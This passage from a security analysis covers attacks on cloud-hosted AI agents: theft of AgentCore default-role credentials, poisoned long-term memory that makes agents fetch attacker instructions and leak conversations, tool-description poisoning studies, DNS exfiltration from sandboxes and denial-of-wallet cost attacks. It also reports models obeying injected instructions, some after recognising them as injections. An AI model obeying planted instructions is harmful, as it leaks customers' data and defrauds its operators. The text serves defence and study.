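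This exact message wouldn't work against the support agent as described so far. The agent's web-page tool is a separate Lambda function, Lambda keeps credentials in environment variables, and that function's role permits almost nothing. The shop would be exposed if it moved the orchestrator to AgentCore Runtime, ran the web-page tool in the same microVM and accepted the default role. A team short of time could easily do this, because it takes less work than writing separate functions and roles.

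With the credentials on their own computer, Zenity's researchers tried out what the default role allowed. Cornelißen lists the permissions and their use.

| Permission | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| DescribeLogGroups | listed every agent and memory identifier in the region |
| Read access to all image repositories | downloaded every agent's image, with its source code |
| InvokeAgentRuntime | called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
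| ListActors, ListSessions, ListEvents | read the private conversations of all users |
| CreateEvent, DeleteEvent | changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
| GetSecretValue, GetResourceApiKey | obtained keys and login secrets for connected services |

Even the permission to list log groups was useful to an attacker. A log group is a named container for a program's logs. Listing the groups doesn't reveal their contents, but the group names identified the agents and their memories. An attacker could therefore find a memory identifier without downloading an image, so AWS couldn't have closed the route that Unit 42 found just by keeping the identifier out of the image.

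The secrets extended the attack beyond AgentCore. According to Spcnet.it, they included API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to each other, and login secrets for company systems and outside services. An outside service that accepts a stolen key doesn't check the AWS role, so narrowing the role later doesn't stop the attacker from using the key. Spcnet.it also describes the attacker obtaining credentials with wider powers in the organisation, but only as a theoretical possibility.

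Unit 42 described the default roles as reaching the whole account, while Zenity described them as reaching every AgentCore resource in the same account and AWS region (the geographical area where a customer chooses to run a service). A company that runs all its agents in one region would notice no difference. An attacker did not cross into another customer's account in either case.

### How the attacker stays after the credentials expire

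Zenity's most troubling step was to alter other agents' memory. AgentCore stores each conversation as a series of events, and the orchestrator gives earlier events to the model as context. An attacker who can create events can add a statement the customer never made, and one who can delete events can remove a refusal. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* page lists reading, deleting and hijacking private conversations among the results.

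The researchers gained more lasting control through long-term memory, which carries facts from one conversation to the next. They wrote entries into other agents' memories telling them to fetch a particular web address before every answer and follow the instructions on that page. Cornelißen points out that stolen credentials expire within hours, while a poisoned memory remains. Because the attacker controls the page, they can change the instructions each day without accessing the victim's cloud account again. Spcnet.it describes one such instruction, which made an agent forward future conversations to the attacker.

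In the shop, an entry of this kind would reach the model each time an affected customer returned. The model could then call the web-page tool, receive new instructions and leave no sign of them in its answer. The customer would think they were dealing with the shop's ordinary agent, and its code, prompt and model would all be unchanged. Even if the shop replaced every credential and rewrote every role, the entry would remain in the store until somebody found and deleted it.

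### What AWS changed, and when

The dates from the two disclosures overlap, so they are easier to compare side by side. The entries about Zenity follow Zenity's own account, as Cornelißen reports it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's roles to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports the access to the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role and its reach |
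| 28 January 2026 | AWS gives Unit 42 clarifications on its findings |
| 14 February 2026 | AgentCore moves to version 2 of the metadata service for newly deployed agents |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause; the role stays the same |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
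| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds a much narrower role |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes |

The February change made the first step harder. Under version 1 of the metadata service, a program could obtain credentials with the same kind of request that fetches a web page. Version 2 requires the program to ask for a session token with a different type of request and then present that token. Many web tools can only fetch pages, so they can't complete the exchange. A shell tool can, and so can a web tool that lets the model choose the type of request and its headers. The change therefore protects agents with simple tools much better than coding agents.

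The default role, which let an attacker with one stolen identity access every agent, stayed unchanged for at least another four months. When Zenity checked on 29 September, the role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or use the secrets store, and AWS had tightened other permissions. Zenity doesn't know exactly when the change happened, only that it was after the check on 22 June. Spcnet.it reports no sign that anyone used the chain against real victims.

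Companies that deployed agents before the autumn still need to check their agents' permissions. A role belongs to the customer's account and normally keeps its permissions until somebody edits it, so a better default for new agents doesn't necessarily fix the permissions of older ones. They also need to look for memory entries that nobody on their team can explain.

### Who answers for an unsafe default?

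AWS doesn't accept that AgentCorruption was a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research shows "expected and documented behavior". There is a serious case for this view. A program that acts under a role needs credentials, and programs on AWS's virtual machines usually get them from a metadata service. The default role permitted every call the researchers made with it. They didn't break encryption, escape from a microVM or reach other customers. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, customers are responsible for access permissions, and AWS now tells them in the toolkit's documentation not to use the toolkit's roles in production.

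A quick-start tool also has to work for people who have never written a permission policy. If the default role is too narrow, a developer's first agent fails with an access error, and many developers will respond by adding a wildcard themselves. Some customers do want their agents to call each other, and AWS could reasonably say that it can't guess which agents should.

AWS's own tool wrote the role, attached it and reported a successful deployment. This weakens the case for holding customers responsible under the shared responsibility model, which assigns permissions to customers because they choose them. Many customers here would have chosen nothing beyond the launch command. The agent can also go from test to production without any change to its role, for example when a developer shows it to colleagues who like it and someone puts its address on the website.

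The documentation is a weaker defence than it sounds, because AWS added the warning about production only after Unit 42 reported the problem, too late for developers who had already launched agents. They could inspect the permissions, but reading the policy would help only if they knew what an asterisk after "memory" implies.

AWS later removed the permissions to invoke other agents, read private conversations and open the secrets store. This also counts against its position, because it could hardly have removed them if they had been essential. Zenity had reported the role on 12 January, eight weeks after Unit 42's report. The two sets of permissions match closely enough to suggest that both teams were looking at the same design. If so, AWS left it in place for at least seven months after the first warning.

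AWS has a good argument about the metadata service, because making credentials available to a program is a normal part of running it. Its argument about the role is poor, because giving a public chatbot access to every other agent's conversations is a design choice. AWS could correct that choice once for everyone, whereas each customer had to discover it separately. Customers still have to decide what their agents need, since no provider can know that the shop's agent should read orders but not invoices.

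Spcnet.it found no CVE number for the AgentCorruption chain, although related code-injection flaws in the starter toolkit did receive numbers. CVE numbers identify entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and many companies run scanners that check their systems against it. When the provider regards the behaviour as intended, those scanners have nothing to match and there is no patch to install, so a company learns of the problem only if someone there reads security news or examines the role.

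### A similar default on Google's cloud

Google's Vertex AI had a similar weakness. In *Double Agents* (2026), researchers at Palo Alto Networks deployed an agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine and had it request credentials from Google's metadata service. By default, the agent ran as a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its products can work inside a customer's project. The researchers extracted the credentials and could use them to read the data in every storage bucket in the project and to access Google's private repositories of container images for the platform.

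Google revised its documentation to explain more clearly how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with their own service account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. AWS gave Unit 42 much the same answer, and in both cases the customer has to restrict the agent's permissions.

Customers are harder to blame for excessive permissions on Vertex AI than on AWS. An AWS customer could view and edit the toolkit's role in their own account. On Vertex AI, the default identity belonged to Google's product, and a developer who never supplied another might not have known that the agent had an identity. The cause seems to be the same for both providers, since an account with enough permissions for any agent will almost always have too many for a particular one.

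### How far a narrow role helps

The usual advice after both AWS disclosures is to give every agent its own role, limited to its own resources. Cornelißen expects this to confine the damage to the hijacked agent. That is right for the attack chains that Unit 42 and Zenity demonstrated, because an agent that can open only its own image and memory can't use another agent's identifier to open that agent's. Tools can draft such a role from a record of the calls an agent makes.

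But an agent may be able to do more than its own role permits, because a component that can start another and choose its input can use some of the other's permissions. To find everything an agent can do, a reviewer has to start with the agent's role, add the role of everything it can run or instruct, and repeat this for each added role until there are no new ones. In the shop, the orchestrator's role can't access the payment key, but the orchestrator can still cause refunds by calling the refund function.

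Some combinations of permissions are worse because they let an attacker choose which role to use. On AWS, the PassRole permission lets its holder attach an existing role to a resource. Elastic warns that someone who also has permission to create AgentCore resources can create a code interpreter, attach a powerful role to it and run code as that role. Neither permission gives access to customer records on its own, so a reviewer who examines them one at a time may see nothing wrong.

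Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Skyhawk Security ran its automated attacker against a company's production systems, starting from a low-privilege role. The company had already reduced its permissions and addressed its security platform's critical findings. According to Skyhawk, the tool found a chain of valid, intentional permissions that led to control of the company's entire AWS organisation. Skyhawk sells the tool and didn't name the company, so outsiders can't judge whether the permissions were as tight as it says. The mechanism is still believable, since the PassRole example needs only two steps.

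The shop could create a short chain of its own without noticing. Suppose the developers let the document-search function write its index to the same storage bucket that holds the tool definitions. The function's role can't issue refunds, but an attacker who controls that role can rewrite the refund tool's description, and the orchestrator will send the new wording to the model with the next customer's message.

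## What can go wrong in the stores that hold configuration, secrets and memory?

A cloud function can't rely on anything surviving from one call to the next, so for every message the orchestrator loads the prompt, the tool definitions and the customer's history from outside stores. It then sends the model whatever it finds there. Someone who edits one of those records, such as a tool description, quickly changes what the agent does without changing the code of any of the six functions.

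Write access to the stores is therefore almost as serious as write access to the code. Someone who rewrites the prompt can't remove a check inside a function, such as the approval rule for refunds above 50 euros, but can have the agent grant smaller refunds to anyone who asks.

Companies also tend to guard code more carefully than configuration. A change to a function usually goes through review, tests and a deployment that leaves a record, whereas a support manager may be able to edit a prompt in a web form. The security company XM Cyber, writing in The Hacker News (2026), described eight attack paths through Amazon Bedrock. An attacker can carry out five of them by changing configuration: where the logs go, an agent's base prompt, the steps of a workflow, the content filters or a shared prompt template. A prompt edit doesn't trigger a redeployment, so monitoring for new versions of an application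 will miss it. XM Cyber doesn't say how often real accounts grant these permissions too widely.

Stored text can even become program code. AgentCore's command-line tool can import an existing Bedrock agent by generating a Python program from its stored settings. One of these settings is an instruction for working with another agent. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026), a user with permission to link two agents could write that instruction so that Python treated part of it as code. The code would then run with the credentials of the developer's laptop or the deployed agent. AWS fixed the tool, but customers also had to regenerate the programs for agents they had already imported. The starter toolkit had a related flaw that an outsider could exploit. It didn't verify who owned a storage bucket, and AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) warns that a remote attacker might therefore inject code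 into an agent while the toolkit was building it.

The support agent's stores differ in who uses them and in how long a planted change would last.

| Store | Who normally reads it | Who normally writes it | How long a planted change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | orchestrator, developers | developers, perhaps support managers | until someone restores the old text |
| Tool definitions | orchestrator or gateway | developers, or the owner of an outside MCP server | until someone corrects or removes the tool |
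| Secrets | the function that needs each one | whoever manages the outside account | until someone replaces the value |
| Environment variables | all code inside the function, staff who can view its settings | anyone who may configure the function | until someone corrects the settings |
| Conversation memory | orchestrator | orchestrator, using text from customers and tools | until it expires or someone deletes it |

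Conversation memory is the only one of these that strangers help to write in the ordinary course of business.

### Prompts and tool definitions

An attacker who can read the prompt learns which claims the agent will accept. If the prompt contains a rule that broken items under 50 euros need no photograph, a dishonest customer knows to report a broken item and ask for less than 50 euros. The tool definitions reveal what the agent can do and which arguments each tool needs.

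An attacker who can change the stored prompt can affect every customer at once. The attacker could add a line instructing the agent to send a copy of each answer to an "archive" address, and the model would have difficulty distinguishing that line from the shop's genuine instructions, which arrive by the same route.

Changing a tool's description is less obvious and can work nearly as well. In tool-description poisoning, an attacker adds instructions for the model to a tool's description. The tool doesn't have to run, because the model reads the description anyway. For example, the search tool's description could contain a false rule about how to use the email tool.

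In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the technique with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of 1,348 cases, they added one poisoned tool to the model's list, made an innocent request and recorded which call the model produced. An attack counted as successful only if the model misused a legitimate tool, for instance by changing an email's recipient. The success rate averaged 36.5% and was highest, at 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

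Instructions that Wang and colleagues borrowed from ordinary prompt-injection tests almost never worked inside a description. The model reads a description before it has a task, so it has no occasion to act on a bare command. An effective description also specifies when the instruction applies and gives a plausible reason for it.

MCPTox measured only what the models tried to do, but Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, executed the models' tool calls. They tested 18 models with 11 agent frameworks, which are libraries for building orchestrators, and with OpenAI's API without a framework. Each agent had access to a benign MCP server, a malicious one and a file containing a secret. Across 45 attack scenarios, the attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 completed tests.

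The researchers confirmed that the secret reached their own server in only 255 tests, or 2.8%. That figure probably understates the harm. In about half of the successful attacks, the model passed the attacker's address to a tool on the malicious server, which the researchers had built only to record the call. A real attacker's tool could have kept whatever the model sent.

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded in 49.7% of tests on Amazon Nova Pro and 0.4% on Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 tests, a large change from the refusal rates in MCPTox. But newer models aren't always safer, as Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, though in four of those it identified the attack as a prompt injection and still carried it out.

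None of the frameworks inspected the descriptions or compared them with earlier versions. A server's owner could therefore show the shop a harmless description and change it after approval. The framework Pydantic AI had a lower attack rate than most, 16.6%, mainly because it rejects two tools with the same name. That check wouldn't stop someone who edits the shop's own refund tool. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five.

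Attack success rates vary more among finished products. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested four kinds of tool poisoning on seven MCP clients and found success rates from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor. The program around the model may account for some of that range, but four kinds of attack are too few to rank the clients reliably.

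A shared gateway can spread a poisoned tool description to the agents that use it. Salameh's *Inside the Agent Stack* describes a demonstration by Zenity in which an insider added a malicious MCP server to an AgentCore gateway used by a company's finance agents. The server's name suggested a connection to Salesforce, the customer-records system. The agents automatically discovered the server's tool, whose description contained instructions to call it at the end of every conversation and pass along the user's request and the agent's answer. The tool then sent both to the insider's storage.

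One of those agents was an assistant that only the chief financial officer could log in to. The login worked as intended, but the agent itself leaked the officer's revenue summary. The support agent would have the same weakness if its gateway included an outside MCP server, because the server's owner could write part of the agent's instructions without any permissions in the shop's cloud account.

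### Secrets, environment variables and function code

An attacker who reads the payment key can do more harm than one who overwrites it, because the key lets them issue refunds directly. Overwriting it would mostly break the refund tool.

An attacker can sometimes do more harm by changing environment variables than by reading them. Suppose the shop keeps the web address of its hosted model in one. An attacker who changes it to the address of their own server will receive every conversation and can reply in the model's place, requesting any tool with any arguments. Making the model resistant to prompt injection would not prevent this, because the orchestrator would no longer be calling that model.

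Developers also leave secrets in places where an attacker can find them more easily. *The Risk of Exposed Cloud Functions and How to Harden* (de Jong, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, frequently finds public serverless applications without authentication during its assessments. In one of de Jong's examples, a function opens whichever file the caller names. An attacker can use it to read settings files, environment variables and the function's source code, including any passwords written there. In another, the function passes its input to a shell, and the attacker uses it to obtain a token for the function's cloud account. Both examples are simplified, and de Jong gives no figures for how many exposed functions contain secrets.

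De Jong recommends using a dedicated secrets store and letting each function read only the secrets it needs. This keeps the payment key out of source files and settings, but someone who can run code in the refund function can still request the key from the store, as the function does. On Lambda, a flaw that only lets an attacker read files may be enough to get the key, because the environment variables include the role's temporary credentials.

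### Conversation memory

Reading the conversation memory exposes customers' personal details, and writing to it can give the agent a false past.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text can reach long-term memory. Someone can tell the agent to remember it, or the agent can save it under a standing rule to keep useful facts. The agent can also include it in a summary of a long conversation, or in a procedure it creates from a completed task for later use. Only the first needs anything that looks like a command. For example, the customer with the teapot could mention in the chat that the shop has agreed to refund their orders without returns, and a helpful agent might reasonably store that as a fact about the customer.

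Filters built to catch prompt injection often miss attacks that resemble ordinary information. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best, PromptArmor, detected 42.5% of these attacks, compared with 84.4% of attacks with recognisable instructions.

In 2025, Unit 42 used a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents to demonstrate how an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory through its conversation summaries. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions for the next session. The attacker persuaded a user to give the assistant the address of a web page with hidden text. The text imitated the markers around the conversation in the summarising prompt, so the model treated part of the page as its own instructions and copied it into the summary.

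The assistant behaved normally for the rest of that session. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, it made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server. Unit 42 had left AWS's optional guardrails off. AWS replied that its filter for prompt attacks would protect effectively, and Unit 42 agreed that AWS's built-in protections can stop this particular attack.

In Zenity's scenario, the insider used a tool's response instead. By that point the insider had left the company and lost all access, but the malicious server was still connected to the gateway. A new version of its tool returned text that planted an instruction in the memory of the company's public website agent, telling it to encrypt new sales records with the attacker's key. The memory was badly configured and let users share records, so one entry could affect all of them. Salameh notes that AWS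 publishes guidelines for separating users' memories in AgentCore but doesn't enforce them. If the shop separates its customers' memories properly, the teapot customer's lie can influence only that customer's refunds.

A forged conversation history can trigger a tool call without deceiving the model. A caller to AgentCore's harness, AWS's ready-made program for running an agent, could supply a message history ending in an entry that looked like the model's decision to use a tool, and the harness would run the tool. AWS (2026) fixed this flaw on 31 July.

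The website Automation Switch reports that Microsoft observed 50 distinct memory-poisoning prompts from 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026. This figure counts attempts, whether or not they worked.

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model for both, and found that success depends heavily on how an agent saves and loads its memories.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
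|---|---|---|
| Attacks that stored the poison | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored entries that influenced a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw must search for an entry before using it. The shop's orchestrator resembles Hermes in that it loads earlier conversation with every message.

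Whether a false memory affects the agent also depends on the subject of the later request. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false memories about the user in documents and tested six models. When the goal was to make the agent take an action, the whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of later requests on a related subject and at most 5% of unrelated ones. That suits a dishonest customer, because a lie about refunds only needs to take effect when the customer asks for one.

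Text from tools, such as delivery notes, may deserve the most suspicion. *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories corrupted 55% to 67% of responses across ten agents without defences, and that entries from tool results or other agents did more damage than entries from users.

### Is stored poison worse than a stolen credential?

Poisoned memory is often described as the greater danger because it can last much longer than a temporary credential. The token in de Jong's example expires after an hour, while Bedrock Agents can keep memories for up to 365 days, and AgentCore's starter toolkit set a limit of 30 days in Unit 42's later test. The payment key isn't a temporary credential, so the comparison doesn't apply to it.

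A memory can also lose its influence long before it expires. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, with reported success above 70% on most datasets, had been tested largely in idealised settings. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used conditions closer to normal use. They gave an agent a series of separate tasks with one shared memory, poisoned a single tool result and counted the later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They repeated this with five memory systems.

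In some runs, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The poison then had less effect in every system because it competed with so much other material. It influenced 5.3% of later tasks in Memora, the most affected system, and none in Letta. Even so, 45% of Memora's runs had at least one affected task. Weak poison has many chances to affect a customer who returns often.

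An expiry date may not remove the poison either, because an agent that acts on a false memory can save a new record of what it did. In A-MEM, another of the five systems, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poison optimised for that system retrieved at least one such copy. If the shop's store deletes each entry 30 days after it was written, a copy made on day 29 will last until day 59, and deleting the original entry won't remove it.

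Prompts and tool definitions usually have no expiry date, but they are much easier to check than conversation memory. The shop has one main prompt and five short definitions, and a developer can compare them with an approved copy in minutes. Conversation memory may contain thousands of entries written by a model, and the shop has no approved copy to compare them with. Keeping old versions of prompts and definitions makes recovery quick, as long as the attacker can't choose which version is live. XM Cyber describes an attacker who switches an application to a poisoned version.

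Stolen credentials are worse than poisoned data for bulk theft. An attacker with the orchestrator's role could copy every customer's history within an hour, and the credentials' later expiry would not undo the theft. Poisoned data works less reliably, since the model has to follow it each time and the functions' own checks still apply. But it is worse for harm that builds up slowly, such as a small fraud repeated every week or a leak of future conversations.

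An attacker doesn't have to choose between them. In AgentCorruption, Zenity's researchers used temporary credentials to plant lasting memories.

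## Do short-lived, isolated and automatically scaled functions limit the damage?

Cloud functions seem to limit the damage an attacker can do. Each contains a small amount of code, can have a narrow role, and runs in its own microVM on a host that the cloud provider patches. An attacker who breaks into the shop's order function finds no company network to explore, and the microVM shuts down within hours. If the shop ran all its tools as one program on an ordinary server, the same break-in could give the attacker every permission the agent has and last for months.

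This case for serverless design is only partly right, because most of these properties protect the machine, while attacks on agents mostly exploit the machine's permissions.

### What a microVM separates

Cloud providers run code from many customers on the same physical computers. Containers keep programs apart with little overhead, but containers on one computer share a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A program that exploits a kernel bug may reach programs in other containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the simulated hardware. A microVM simulates only the few devices that a short-lived program needs, so it starts quickly and gives attackers less to target.

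AWS runs both Lambda functions and AgentCore's Code Interpreter in Firecracker microVMs. BeyondTrust (2026) praised this isolation as stronger than what other vendors of hosted agents provide, in an article that otherwise criticises AgentCore. But Unit 42, Zenity and Garcia all obtained AgentCore credentials without breaking out of a microVM.

In the shop, this isolation makes no difference to the teapot refund, in which every function did its normal job inside its own microVM.

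### How name lookups carried data out of a sandbox

A microVM also needs network rules, because stolen data can leave through any connection the machine has. Code Interpreter has three network modes. Public mode can reach the internet, VPC mode connects to a private network that the customer controls, and Sandbox mode was originally described as providing "complete isolation with no external access". According to Unit 42, customers who believed this description often gave interpreters in Sandbox mode powerful roles that they would never have given to one in Public mode.

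Researchers at Unit 42 found that the metadata service listed an address in Amazon's S3 storage service where the microVM could upload logs. Reaching S3 requires a DNS lookup, so they tried looking up an unrelated public website and got an answer. The sandbox blocked connections to the website itself, but the lookup had already left AWS's network. This let them send data out through DNS tunnelling, and an attacker could also send instructions back in the replies.

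BeyondTrust used the same gap to control a sandbox interactively. The attack began with a spreadsheet containing planted instructions. If an agent read it while preparing an analysis, the agent would write Python that followed those instructions, and the interpreter would start querying the attacker's name server for commands. Through these DNS lookups, the researchers used the access granted by the interpreter's role to list the storage buckets in their test account and copy out sample customer records and API keys.

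AWS reproduced the problem BeyondTrust had reported in September 2025, deployed a fix on 1 November and then rolled it back. In December, it decided to change the documentation instead and gave the researcher a $100 voucher for its merchandise shop. In its public statement, AWS said that its services were "operating as expected", that Sandbox mode needed DNS to work with S3, and that VPC mode offered complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

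A sandbox needs to look up S3's address, as AWS said, but not every other name on the internet, and the April fix showed that AWS could block those other lookups. In its current documentation, *Resource management*, AWS promises only limited access to AWS services, including S3. Customers can also check their settings with an AWS rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which rejects both Sandbox mode and Public mode because neither counts as private networking.

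Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reported that on 26 April VPC mode still let DNS lookups out unless the customer had added a DNS firewall. Customers who moved to VPC mode on AWS's advice may therefore still have the leak that AWS has since closed in Sandbox mode.

### When agents share one environment

Isolation also depends on what the provider chooses to separate. Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for customer-service chatbots, lets developers add Python snippets called Code Blocks to an agent's workflow. Google ran this code on Cloud Run, its serverless container service, where all agents that used Code Blocks in the same project shared one environment. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker could use one of these agents to take over the others.

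Code in the environment could change the files there, including the program that executed the Code Blocks. A malicious Code Block could replace that program with an altered version, which would then run the Code Blocks of every agent in the project. The altered program could copy conversations to an outside server or make an agent ask customers to log in again to collect their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the developer's console would show nothing unusual. Google's logs didn't record the overwritten file, and customers couldn't inspect the environment because Google managed it.

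The environment also had open internet access, even for customers who had set up Google's controls to stop data leaving their project. Its metadata service supplied credentials for a Google-owned account, though one with few privileges.

This attack required permission to edit at least one agent, so a contractor who maintained a harmless question-and-answer bot could have started it, but a stranger in the chat could not. Google let administrators grant that permission for a single agent, so administrators had little reason to think that doing so put the other agents at risk.

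Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Neither company knows of a real attack. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google spokesperson says customers don't need to do anything, but Varonis says both companies recommend checking past changes to the agents. Checking is safer, since customers can't tell from the fix whether somebody used the flaw before June.

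### What remains after a call ends

Because of warm reuse, anything a call leaves in global variables or the temporary directory is still there when the next one arrives.

This can expose data without any attacker. Suppose the shop's orchestrator keeps the current conversation in a global list, and a bug leaves the old messages there when a new conversation starts. The second customer's prompt then includes the first customer's complaint and address, and the model may mention them in its answer. A Lambda instance serves only one function, so the leak can expose data to the shop's other customers but not to other AWS customers. AgentCore Runtime prevents this particular leak by giving each session a separate microVM.

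An attacker who can run code in a function can also leave code there that remains after the call ends. Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues (2026), in *Serverless AI Security*, altered Python's module cache, which holds the libraries a program has already loaded. The change lasted as long as the instance did and affected every later call it handled.

The researchers had deployed the same machine-learning services on AWS Lambda, Azure Functions and Google Cloud Functions. The services used models such as ResNet-50 and BERT to classify images, process text and make recommendations. Each function had 512 MB to 2 GB of memory and 30 to 60 seconds to finish a call. Web requests, file uploads and queue messages could trigger the functions. The researchers used the global variables and temporary files to recover images and text from earlier calls, along with the models' predictions and the users' identifiers.

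They also measured how long callers had to wait.

| Platform | Cold start | Warm call | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda | 3.2 s | 0.3 s | 10.6 |
| Azure Functions | 4.1 s | 0.4 s | 10.2 |
| Google Cloud Functions | 3.8 s | 0.5 s | 7.6 |

An outsider can use the difference in response time to tell whether anyone has called the function recently. That reveals little about a busy support agent, which is nearly always warm. Overloading is a more practical concern. As few as 50 simultaneous requests disrupted functions with models larger than 500 MB, because each new instance had to load the model before it could answer. The shop's functions would start faster because its model runs elsewhere.

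Pathade and colleagues also claim to have extracted information about other customers' models on the same hardware by timing the processor's cache. If they did this on Lambda, it would be a serious finding against microVM isolation. But they don't report which platform they used, how they got their code onto the same computer as the target, or how often their conclusions were correct.

### Small functions with large permissions

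Splitting an agent into small functions limits the damage only if each function has narrow permissions. In an audit of public code repositories, Pathade and colleagues found that 72% of functions had more permissions than they needed, 34% had full access to storage services, and 19% had administrative access to databases. The paper doesn't give the number of functions or explain how the researchers determined what each one needed. Public repositories also contain many tutorials and demonstrations, whose developers have little reason to restrict permissions carefully, so the share of functions with excess permissions could be lower in production.

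Patching the hosts also gives limited protection, because the provider doesn't update the libraries that customers package with their code. The researchers scanned 150 serverless machine-learning repositories and found that 68% contained at least one known vulnerability, and 23% included a dependency with a critical flaw that could let an attacker run code.

To address these problems, Pathade and colleagues built a defence called Serverless AI Shield. Before deployment, it checks a function's libraries and model, and analyses the code to write a role with narrow permissions. At runtime, it inspects requests, clears memory and temporary files between calls, and keeps logs for investigators. The paper reports that the Shield detected 94.2% of attacks and raised a false alarm 2.3% of the time, while adding 8.7% to response times, 12.3% to cold starts and 11.4% to running costs.

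These results are hard to assess. The paper doesn't report how many attacks the researchers ran, and it compares the Shield with products from three unnamed vendors. It also cites a general survey of serverless computing next to its own latency measurement, but the survey can't be the source of that figure.

The detection rate also doesn't apply to tool-using agents, because the test functions only returned predictions and didn't take actions such as issuing refunds. The Shield checks for manipulated inputs and for suspicious series of queries that could help an attacker copy a model, and the teapot customer's delivery note is neither. Clearing memory between calls and narrowing roles would still help protect an agent. The false alarms would be a burden, since a rate of 2.3% on the shop's 5,000 daily messages means 115 false alarms a day.

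### Denial of wallet

A flood of requests can crash a single server, but on a serverless platform the provider starts more copies of the function and charges the owner for them. A denial-of-wallet attack exploits this by deliberately and repeatedly triggering functions in large numbers until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) gave the first academic definition of the attack, though the term is older and appears in a report on serverless risks by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) stresses that the service keeps working, unlike in an ordinary denial-of-service attack, so the owner may notice nothing until the invoice arrives.

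Kelly and colleagues ran their tests on a private serverless platform to avoid paying for them. One computer triggered more than 130,000 calls in an hour, though a limit on requests from a single address could contain it. They expected a real attacker to use many computers at a modest rate so that the traffic looked like growing popularity, a method they called leeching. A victim might even hire staff or borrow money to meet the false demand.

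Attackers can also make each call more expensive. A Lambda function that shrinks images took 0.24 seconds for a picture 540 pixels wide and 9.9 seconds for one 8,640 pixels wide. Kelly and colleagues estimated that 1,000 computers, each uploading 2,000 ordinary phone photos an hour, would cost the owner of such a function roughly $40,000 a month.

That estimate can be checked against Lambda's prices. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, lists them for 2026 as $0.20 per million requests plus $0.0000166667 per gigabyte-second (one gigabyte of memory used for one second). The attack would produce 1.44 billion calls in a 30-day month, each using half a gigabyte for 2.95 seconds, and would cost about $35,700. It would also keep more than 1,600 copies of the function busy at once, which would be easy to notice. At the time of the paper, nobody had publicly reported a real attack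 of this kind.

### Why agents are more expensive to attack

Each message to an agent also costs money at the model provider, which charges by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, show how the charges add up when the orchestrator resends the whole conversation with every call. If the prompt and the customer's message take *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, the total input over *N* model calls is

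N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

If an agent's input starts at 2,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000, four calls use 14,000 input tokens in total and 40 calls use 860,000. The input for 40 calls costs about 61 times as much as for four, because each call includes all the earlier results.

An attacker who controls a tool's results can exploit this growth. In most of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested, the tool returned a plausible answer padded with extra text and encouraged the agent to make another call, for example to fetch the next page. They assumed the attacker had taken over a service the agent already used. The shop's web-page tool makes the attack easier, because a customer can ask the agent to look at photographs of the damage on a page the customer owns.

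The researchers ran 243 sessions on six families of models. In the sessions for which they had prices, attacks cost $0.82 on average and up to $3.40, whereas normal sessions cost $0.014 on average and at most $0.025. Their headline figure, a 14,293-fold increase in input, compares the input of a whole session with that of its first model call, so a long conversation that starts with a short question would score high even without an attack.

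Session length also explains part of the gap in dollars. In a separate test with four turns per session, the basic attack raised the cost by only 25% on one provider and 31% on another. Most of the damage seems to come from making the agent run for more turns.

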